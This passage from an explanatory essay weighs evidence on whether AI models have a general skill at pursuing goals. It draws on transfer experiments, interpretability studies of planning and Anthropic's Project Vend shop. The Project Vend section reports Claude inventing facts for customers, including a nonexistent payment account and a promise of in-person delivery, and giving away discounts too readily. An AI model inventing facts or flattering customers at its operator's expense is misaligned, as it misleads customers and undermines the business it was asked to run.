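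Thoroughly scrambling the easy board first would probably work around the problem, because the network nearly always solves boards scrambled that way. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably be a better fix, and it is what someone who holds the separate-skills view would recommend.

Bhatia's network shows that imitation alone can produce expert play without a general way of reaching the goal. The result doesn't carry over directly to frontier models, because the network had one narrow source of data, no chance to reason before moving and no reinforcement learning, which would have penalised its failures if the training had included easy boards. Finding out whether broader training produces something more general requires experiments that change the training and measure the effect in other domains.

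## Training experiments on transfer between domains

Training a model in one domain and testing it in another is the most direct test of whether skill at steering outcomes is general. If it is, practice in one domain should improve performance in others, not just in the domain practised. These experiments also remove some of the doubt about what a model has practised, because the researchers choose the last part of its training.

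### What a clean experiment needs

If training a model on mathematics raises its score on planning problems, the cause could be better planning or just better-formatted answers. A *base model*, one that has only been pretrained, often fails to put its answer where the marking program looks for it. If a base model plans correctly 50% of the time and formats 40% of its answers properly, it scores 50% × 40% = 20%. Training on mathematics might raise the share of properly formatted answers to 90% without improving the planning, and the score would still rise to 45%.

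A good control is a second copy of the model, trained with the same amount of computation on tasks that have the same answer format but involve little steering, such as recalling facts. If the copy trained on steering tasks gains more on planning than the control does, the difference is much more likely to come from steering. The researcher should also record the length of the answers, since a model that has learned to write more can also reason more. The training problems should share no content with the test, which is hard to arrange for mathematics and code because many programming exercises are essentially mathematics problems.

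The main studies each lack at least one of these controls, usually the second copy. Dividing the average gain in other domains by the gain in the training domain gives a rough way to compare the studies. This ratio should be near zero if skills are separate and well above zero if they are shared. The comparison is rough because a model that already scores 90% in a domain has little left to gain there.

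### Mathematics, code and logic puzzles

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of two base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (mostly predicting what a program will output) and questions about tables. They then tested every copy in all six.

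Scores in mathematics, code and science rose whichever domain a copy of the model was trained on. Scores in the other three domains rose much less unless the copy was trained on the domain being tested. Training in other domains readily raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests, but it raised them less on hard tests and barely at all on the hardest.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining covers mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that almost any reinforcement learning brings out ability the model already has. They cite earlier work in which even random rewards raised mathematics scores. They also found that, with 64 attempts per problem in a mathematics contest, their smaller base model was as likely to succeed at least once as the version trained on all six domains. If they are right, a model that gets better at mathematics after training on tables has become more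 reliable at using a skill it already had, rather than transferring a new one.

A large gap between models on logic puzzles may not reflect separate skills, because the lower-scoring models were probably failing to answer in the required form. On zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 45% after training on all six domains. Two models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1%. The test gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn more than that.

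Training in one domain can also lower performance in another. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on harder mathematics problems, rather than on a mixture, raised the score on a difficult contest from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on an easy programming test from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more than models trained to imitate written solutions. To check this, the researchers trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. These are the scores in percent:

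| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitating solutions with long reasoning | Imitating solutions without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

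The jump in planning is weaker evidence for a shared core than it looks, even though none of the copies had practised planning. The copy in the last column improved the most at planning and the least at mathematics. If better reasoning learned from mathematics had caused the jump, that copy should have gained the least at planning. A likelier explanation is that the base model often failed to give a usable answer and that all three kinds of training fixed this.

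The planning test also inflates the study's summary figure, which is the average relative gain on reasoning tests outside mathematics divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. Huan and colleagues report a figure of about 80% for reinforcement learning, but it falls to about 15% without the planning test.

The improvement in programming is better evidence of transfer, because both copies trained by imitation got worse at it. But mathematics and programming are closely related, and neither test involves acting in an environment that responds.

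### From games to mathematics

Playing a game requires steering outcomes, and simple games involve little school mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of a game. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly of mathematics. Training on the games raised the score of a base model with 4 billion parameters from 34.0% to 44.5%, and training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%.

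Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help, so practice with the format was not enough. This makes the result more convincing than most. Late in training, the models used similar methods in games and mathematics. For example, a language model that classified their work found that they worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions.

However, a model that had already learned to reason improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%. If the games had taught a new general skill, that model should have improved more. As in Cheng and colleagues' study, much of the gain may come from getting a base model to use reasoning it could already do.

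Transfer between games bears more directly on steering, and it was uneven. The tic-tac-toe specialist won 57% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 24% of its poker games. At poker, the base model had won 22%, and a program that chose its moves at random won 31%. In a dice game that none of the specialists had practised, all three won about 98% of the time, while the base model won 0.2%. Since the gain was this large whatever the training game, the specialists had probably learned to make legal moves.

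### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Studies of *agents*, models that act over many turns and see the results, come closest to testing steering. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five text environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items as in the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in all five. For the larger of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, the scores changed by this many percentage points:

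| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Gains in the training environment (in bold) average about 41 points, compared with 3.4 elsewhere. The corresponding averages for the smaller model are 51 and 3.3.

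In one exception, practice with the search engine raised the shopping score by more than it raised the search score. Xi and colleagues found that the agent had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search bar. That helps in a shop, but it is a search skill rather than a general skill at steering outcomes. Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and an agent trained there came to depend on the list. It then did much worse than before in the shop, which has no such list.

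The gains also were not always larger between domains that seem more similar. ALFWorld and BabyAI both involve moving around and handling objects, but training on search improved performance in BabyAI more than training on ALFWorld's household chores did. The partial-core view predicts that gains shrink as domains become more distant, which fits these results only if distance means something other than difference in subject matter.

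Transfer within one environment was strong. After the larger model practised only the easier shopping tasks, its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%. The agents had therefore learned more than the solutions to the tasks they practised, though little of what they learned helped in other environments.

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training a model in one environment usually lowered its success in others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. They repeated the experiment from a second starting point. Success in the environment the model hadn't trained in fell in 16 of the 18 combinations of starting point, training environment and test environment. For example, training on ALFWorld's household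 tasks cut success in WebShop from 34% to 15%, partly because the model had only just learned to use WebShop, through brief training, and lost some of that new skill.

Some of the damage seems to come from how the agents read their surroundings. Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the text an agent saw during training. With this change, an agent trained on Sokoban succeeded in the shop 25% of the time instead of 15%. The shared-core view predicts that improving a supporting ability in this way will help, but the agent was still worse in the shop than before its Sokoban training.

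Training on Sokoban and SciWorld did the least harm to other skills. The researchers attribute this partly to the amount of planning that both require. If practice at planning protected planning elsewhere, that would fit a shared core. But the evidence is thin, because with only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking. The researchers also measure planning difficulty by the average length of an attempt, which is nearly the same for SciWorld (43.5 steps) as for ALFWorld (42.0), the environment that did the most harm.

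Agents can fail in a new environment because they do not understand its controls, and such failures are weak evidence about their skill at steering outcomes. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a failure that this explanation fits poorly. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did well on the planning domains in its training data but produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two new domains. It wrote the plans in the correct notation and rarely chose forbidden actions, but it looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It seems to have followed the rules well enough but lacked a way to use them to reach a new goal, as the separate-skills view predicts. The paper cautions against drawing a broad conclusion from one small model and two domains.

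A skill can fail to transfer even to larger problems in the same domain. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), models learned Blocksworld by imitating sample plans. Their success rate dropped on problems with six blocks, more than they had trained on, and was close to zero with ten. Xi and colleagues' agents did much better on harder tasks, perhaps because they had learned by trial and error, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

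Prediction appears to transfer more widely than steering. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports training a model only on command-line records to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The model's score rose by 14.2 points on the command line, 11.8 for web search, 11.5 for software projects and 5.0 for calls to other tools, which use a different syntax. The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten of about 100 training steps, so the model may have been learning what the task was rather than how environments work. A model that predicts the result of each action also still has to choose which one to take.

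### Attempts to build a narrow system

If skills are separate, a developer should be able to make a strong system that has only one of them. Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that anyone could easily do this for an AI that designs molecular machinery. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) worked with much simpler tasks and tried both training only on the wanted skill and removing unwanted skills from a broader network.

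The experiments on the first route used tasks about strings of zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, the network must tell whether the number of ones in a particular group of four digits is odd or even. In a fifth task, it must do the same for all 16 digits together. When the training data included all five tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the fifth. When the data included only the fifth, none of 40 learned it, even after two billion examples.

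The likely reason is that a network that has learned the four simple tasks only has to combine four answers, while one that hasn't must discover a rule about 16 digits at once. So broad training can be necessary for a narrow skill. This transfer depends on the simple tasks being parts of the hard one, so it would not follow that practice at chess helps with running a shop. Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived, and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

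For the second route, they trained networks on two groups of such tasks and removed the neurons that mattered least to one group. The networks often kept some skill at the other group, though the amount varied greatly between networks. Further training that penalised unneeded connections removed this remaining skill completely. The two groups had no digits in common, so skills can share neurons in a network without one depending on the other.

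Michaud and colleagues also cut down a billion-parameter language model to specialise it in Python code. This worked better than training a small model from scratch, but removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. Their method therefore found no separate set of Python neurons. They did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities, so the experiment leaves open whether one can isolate a skill in a language model. They regard this question as a test of what generality is. If a model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, developers should be able to extract the ones they want, but if it runs a single algorithm, a narrow system of equal strength may be hard to make.

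Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, tested how much of an underlying ability a tiny network of about 40,000 parameters learns when its task needs only part of that ability. In each round, the network received four weights placed in five slots and had to predict a category for the next round. The correct answer depended only on the total in the first slot and a hidden switch that earlier rounds had set.

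After training, a simple program could read the first slot's total from the network's internal state for 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, the figure fell from about 30% before training to 5–10% after. When Tsiokos used a task in which any slot might matter, all five totals became readable. The networks became good at the part of the arithmetic that the task rewarded, much as the separate-skills view would predict.

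Further training could also quickly damage an ability. Tsiokos took a network that added up the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained it on the prediction task alone. In three runs, a single training update cut the number of correct cases to 393, 5 and 518. Updates a tenth of the size did far less damage. Something similar could explain why the agents in Meta's study lost skills they had stopped practising.

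Tsiokos, the study's only author, also devised Six Birds Theory, a general theory that motivates the task's two-layer design and the hypothesis being tested. The measurements don't depend on the theory, but they cover one family of tasks with three runs per condition, and it is unknown whether large models behave the same way.

### The argument for a partial core

The partial-core view explains strong gains in the trained domain and weak gains elsewhere by the different contributions of each training stage. Pretraining gives a model very broad knowledge and a modest ability to work out new things from the information in front of it. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then adds strong, practised methods. On problems similar to those tasks, the model does real reasoning and can solve problems it has never seen. As problems become less similar, the methods stop applying and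 performance falls back towards the level that pretraining provided.

This resembles the distinction in psychology between crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised methods, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The two are correlated in people, partly because nobody has time to practise everything, so someone who has mastered a great deal probably learns quickly. A model can practise for far longer than a human lifetime, so its mastery of one subject is much weaker evidence of how well it would handle a new one. People who judge a model as they would a person will therefore tend to overestimate it.

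A task can also be far from a model's training because of its length. A project that takes days is unfamiliar to a model whose training tasks took minutes or hours, even if the model knows how to do every step. People also need practice at long projects, and students who have written only short essays often struggle with their first long paper. But people can usually learn from a few examples and from the project itself as they work, and current models are much worse at this.

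A stronger objection is that reinforcement learning also teaches habits that help with almost every task, such as breaking a task into parts and checking the results. Small improvements in these habits matter more on longer tasks. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing five steps without a mistake rises from 77% to 95%, but its chance of completing 50 rises from 8% to 61%. Most of the experiments on transfer use short tasks, so transfer that looks minor in them could make a large difference on long tasks.

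Developers' training efforts are consistent with a partial core of skill shared across domains. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that to teach a model to use a web browser, developers may have to build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. A person needs far less practice to use far more websites. If practice in one domain taught a model most of the skill it needed in others, this effort would be wasteful. However, some of the environments may mainly teach supporting abilities, such as reading a web page, which a model with a shared core would also need.

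### How far transfer reaches

The ratio of gains elsewhere to gains at home varies widely between experiments:

| Experiment | Gain at home (points) | Average gain elsewhere (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld*: predicting the command line, tested on three other environments | 14.2 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| Huan and colleagues: mathematics by reinforcement learning, tested on science, programming and medicine | 26.1 | 9.5 | 0.37 |
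| Liu, Yu and colleagues: one game, tested on the other two | 29.9 | 8.3 | 0.28 |
| Xi and colleagues: one environment, tested on four others (larger model) | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| Liu, Guan and colleagues: one environment, tested on three others (second starting point) | 36.3 | −4.4 | below 0 |

The tests differ too much for the exact figures to mean much, and better-formed answers probably inflate the first three rows. Still, the ratio is highest for prediction, lower for reasoning on paper, and close to zero or negative for agents that act over many turns in unrelated environments. This counts against a strong version of the shared-core view, because a shared steering skill should help most when acting over many turns. A defender can answer that agents in a new environment lack supporting abilities, and the improvement from adding irrelevant details shows that this is partly true. But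 missing abilities are a weaker explanation for the planner that obeyed the rules and still wandered.

Training on mathematics alone improved programming, and training on poker improved mathematics, which is hard to explain if skills are strictly separate. The results therefore best fit the partial-core view, with a core that is fairly weak in models of this size. Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment is well established, and transfer between neighbouring domains such as mathematics and programming is reasonably well supported. No controlled experiment of this kind has shown that practice at steering outcomes in one domain greatly improves steering in a remote one.

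These experiments mostly train on one domain at a time, whereas developers of frontier models train on many. Broader practice might produce a more general skill, and a few results hint that it does. Xi and colleagues found that training in the shop alone raised the score in TextCraft by 7 points, while training in the shop and then in a second environment raised it by 10 to 16. Cheng and colleagues' larger model, trained on six domains, scored 34% on a mixed test outside its training data, against 28–29% for models trained mainly on mathematics. But their smaller model did slightly worse on that test than another model trained on a narrower range of subjects, and none of these comparisons controlled for the amount of training.

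The largest model in these experiments has 35 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly, which suggests that much more skill can transfer between domains in a frontier model, unless OpenAI trained it on similar games. Testing this would mean repeating the experiment with a frontier model and leaving a whole domain out of its training, which only a few companies could afford.

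## Evidence from inside the networks on how models plan

A model can score well in a new domain by using a planning method it learned elsewhere, or by using new shortcuts that happen to work there. Researchers can sometimes tell which it did by examining its *activations*, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. If the shared-core view is right, they should find the model using the same planning mechanism for unrelated tasks.

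### Reading a plan and then changing it

Researchers look for planning in two steps. First, they check whether the network's activations contain information about something it will do later. They usually do this with a *linear probe*, a simple program that uses weighted sums of the activations to predict, for example, the last word of a line of verse before the network has written it. Second, they change the activations that seem to carry the plan and see whether the network's later behaviour changes to match.

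The second step is necessary because a probe can find information that the network never uses, or that has nothing to do with planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far ahead, even though counting in twos requires no planning.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found unused information of this kind in real language models. They gave each model the first line of a rhyming couplet and examined its activations at the line break. In the largest models from three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from these activations much better than from those one word later, which alone would suggest that all three models plan at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different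 rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, this switched the second line to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models kept using the last word of the first line instead.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It represented "rabbit" internally before it wrote the line, and when the researchers altered this representation, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

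A 2026 Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has a similar example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a first line that ended in "night", the model planned to end the second with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the internal representation of "fight" for that of "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

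Choosing an earlier word so that a later word will fit is a very small case of choosing actions to reach an outcome, whereas only knowing the later word in advance is closer to prediction. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also influences the words before it.

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model usually got this right. It had internal features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing them made it less likely to write "an". Smaller models often wrote "a", but those with 4 and 8 billion parameters had weaker versions of the same features, and strengthening these greatly improved their results.

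The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme did not lead up to it. The models usually began the second line with little planning and picked up the rhyme sound near the end. This agrees with Ma and Rui's result for Qwen. Their result for Gemma is only partial evidence of planning, since it shows that the model used the rhyme sound early, but not that it chose its words to suit a particular ending.

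Pretraining may give a model little reason to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure to plan, because the model then has to build on whatever it has already written. If so, small models that have had little such training are poor evidence about planning in frontier models, which have had a great deal.

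### Search inside game-playing networks

Plans are easier to identify in game-playing networks, because researchers know what a plan in a game looks like. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The representations of future moves also passed the second test, since in some positions they were crucial to the network's choice. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position.

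*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned priors, roughly its habits about which moves tend to be good, can override its look-ahead. A similar habit may be why a model advises walking to the car wash.

The most complete evidence of a learned planning procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in game simulator or search program. For each square of the board, they used probes to read from the network whether the agent would later step there, whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

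These predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the agent's activations so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as where it would go next. Depending on which of the three layers they altered, the agent took the long route in 90–99% of attempts, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. They got it to push a box the long way round in 56–81% of attempts, compared with 4–32% after random changes.

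This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a planning procedure. The procedure also worked on some levels with more boxes than the agent had trained on. But its plans consist of squares and pushes, so it could not plan how to run a shop. Because each of these networks learned only one game, neither result could show whether a network trained on many domains would learn one planner or several.

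### Shortcuts in arithmetic and astronomy

Other studies have found collections of shortcuts where one might expect a general method. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each narrow down the answer. For 87 + 67, for example, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 160, another might favour answers that end in 4, and only 154 fits both.

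Such rules can still be steps in a longer calculation. In Anthropic's 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, and 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers. The model may have used rules of thumb to find each value, but it carried out the steps in the right order.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the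 network's answers.

The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found that a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned only as much about the board as its training required, like the tiny networks that learned only the part of the arithmetic their task rewarded.

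The failure with orbits came partly from the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn which intervals were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a network ordinary numbers instead and added noise to its training data. Probes could recover the shape of the planet's ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly when the network received 100 past positions, and the gravitational force almost perfectly when it received only the last two.

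The network with a long view had learned a good model of orbits, but the model was Kepler's geometry, not Newton's mechanics. It also made better long-range predictions than the network with a short view. The geometry would be much less useful for predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine, because the craft then leaves its ellipse. A shortcut that works best on the training task can still work badly on a new one.

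Liu, Sanborn and colleagues read the activations without altering them, so they have not shown that their second network uses the force to make its predictions. None of the orbit networks chooses actions, so the results are evidence about how prediction generalises. They bear on steering only because a planner has to predict the effects of its actions.

### The lookup-table picture

Findings like these make language models look like enormous lookup tables. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) states this view as the rule that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. On this theory, a task's rarity should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. "Chmess", chess with slightly different rules, should therefore be harder for a model than for a person who plays chess equally well.

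The theory resembles the separate-skills view and Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. Testing it requires deciding in advance which tasks count as "sufficiently similar".

A literal table also can't explain a network that solves new Sokoban levels by extending routes from both ends. A more plausible version replaces the table with a huge collection of shallow circuits that each do a small piece of work and pass the result to others. The network has a limited number of layers, so no circuit can do a long calculation in one pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes in a row. If this version is right, a stuck model should tend to try one familiar strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

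One reply is that people are much the same. Experienced firefighters mostly act on the first plan that fits a situation they recognise and rarely compare alternatives, and human short-term memory is small. If people can build reactors with crude rules and a small memory, finding crude rules inside a network does not show that the network lacks general intelligence.

People also rely on simple rules, but they can combine them in new ways when the familiar ones fail, and they learn from the attempt. A model made of shallow circuits still has a shared core if it combines them in the same flexible way in every domain, but not if it has learned a separate set of combinations for each one.

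Another argument is that training favours the second outcome. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, reduces a network's errors on particular examples, which rewards rules that help with those examples. Natural selection instead tests a random mutation over a whole lifetime, so a mutation that helps in many situations has a large advantage. This difference would make Yudkowsky's precedent of human evolution less relevant to neural networks. But evolution has produced many narrow species and only one that builds reactors, so it does not reliably favour generality either.

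### Whether one mechanism serves several domains

Hanna and Ameisen come closest to answering this question for planning, and their results favour separate mechanisms. They found that the Qwen models use different circuits to choose between "a" and "an" and to complete couplets. The successful circuits often follow the same pattern, in which features for a future word activate other features that shape the words before it. But a model can learn this pattern for one task and not for another, which they call "piecemeal planning abilities". Both tasks involve writing a few words of English, so if even these use different circuits, a 14-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have a single planner for both stacking blocks and running a shop.

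Larger models may share more of their features between languages. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion that a smaller model does. The finding is about concepts, though, and a model could use the same concept of a rabbit in French and English without planning the same way in both.

In a 2026 study, Anthropic researchers found a shared format for thoughts a model has not yet put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified a pattern of activations that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. These patterns make up a small part of the activations, but they represented planned rhymes, unstated steps in reasoning and a choice between repeating and changing a previous action.

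Many operations can use the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave answers about China to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

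Suppressing the most active patterns left the model able to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. But at the strongest setting, it failed nearly all questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The Anthropic researchers compare this arrangement to the "global workspace" theory of the human brain, in which many specialised processes read from and write to a common store.

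This is some evidence for a partial core, because a common store would help a skill learned in one domain work in another. It is not evidence of a common planner, since separate planners could all use the same store.

No study appears to have tested directly whether a language model uses the same internal components to plan in unrelated domains. An experiment could start with a model that does well at both Blocksworld and running a simulated shop. Researchers would find the components that carry its plans in Blocksworld and confirm their role by altering them to redirect the plans. They would then disable those components and test the model in both domains. Each domain would also need a control task that requires the same knowledge but no planning, such as reporting what the shop has in stock.

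Suppose that disabling the components cuts success at Blocksworld from 80% to 20%. If success in the shop falls about as far and the stock reports, which serve as the control task, stay accurate, the model probably uses the same components to plan in both domains. If the shop does as well as before, the model probably uses different components to plan there. The control is essential because success could also fall in both domains if the damage were to a workspace that many tasks use, rather than to a shared planner. Suppressing the workspace patterns also made Claude worse at translation and at writing sonnets.

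Failing to find shared components would be weaker evidence than finding them, since current methods can miss a mechanism spread over many parts. Ma and Rui replaced the output of individual attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and no single replacement had a measurable effect on Gemma's rhymes. Replacing five at once changed the rhyme 46% of the time. A planner spread over hundreds of components would be much harder to find. Anthropic's basic method also looks for representations that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so it is better suited to finding "rabbit" than a plan to restock before the weekend.

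Frontier models also do much of their planning in writing. In Anthropic's tests, suppressing the workspace patterns hurt performance on mathematics much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, probably because it did not have to hold the intermediate steps internally. An experiment on a frontier model would therefore have to alter both the written plans and the activations, and outside researchers rarely have access to both.

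## Records of models at work on long tasks and open mathematical problems

Some models have run a shop for months, played one video game for weeks, or worked for days on a single mathematical problem. These tasks require more steering than most tests do, because early mistakes have consequences later and nobody gives the model a full list of the rules. But the records are much messier than experiments, because nobody runs the same shop twice with one thing changed, the tools differ from case to case, people often step in to help, and the oddest failures and greatest successes get most of the attention. A record is most useful when it has enough detail to show why a particular step went wrong.

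### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work and played the wholesaler. The shop followed Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' earlier simulation of the same business.

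The model quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, refused to supply harmful items, and started a pre-order service when a customer suggested one. It still lost money. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and the steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a large number of metal cubes and selling them at a loss. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out.

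Weak memory could explain some of this. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it depended on its notes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, the model announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also invented facts. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and on 1 April it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

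A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. This failure is harder to excuse than the others because the offer was in plain text, the model could look up the price, and its goal was to make a profit. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to what customers asked for. That would explain the discounts but not the missed sale, since selling the Irn-Bru would also have meant agreeing to a customer's request.

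Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop's business improved a great deal. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop without special training as shopkeepers. By December 2025, it had almost no loss-making weeks and had opened branches in New York and London.

Anthropic had changed the tools as well as the model, and two of the changes addressed reasons the first shop failed. The inventory software now always showed what each item had cost, which fixed a weakness in a supporting ability but still left the model to set the price. Anthropic also required the model to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, and counts this among the most effective changes. But a required procedure does part of the planning for the model, so the resulting improvement doesn't show that the model could already plan well and lacked only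 information. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better steering.

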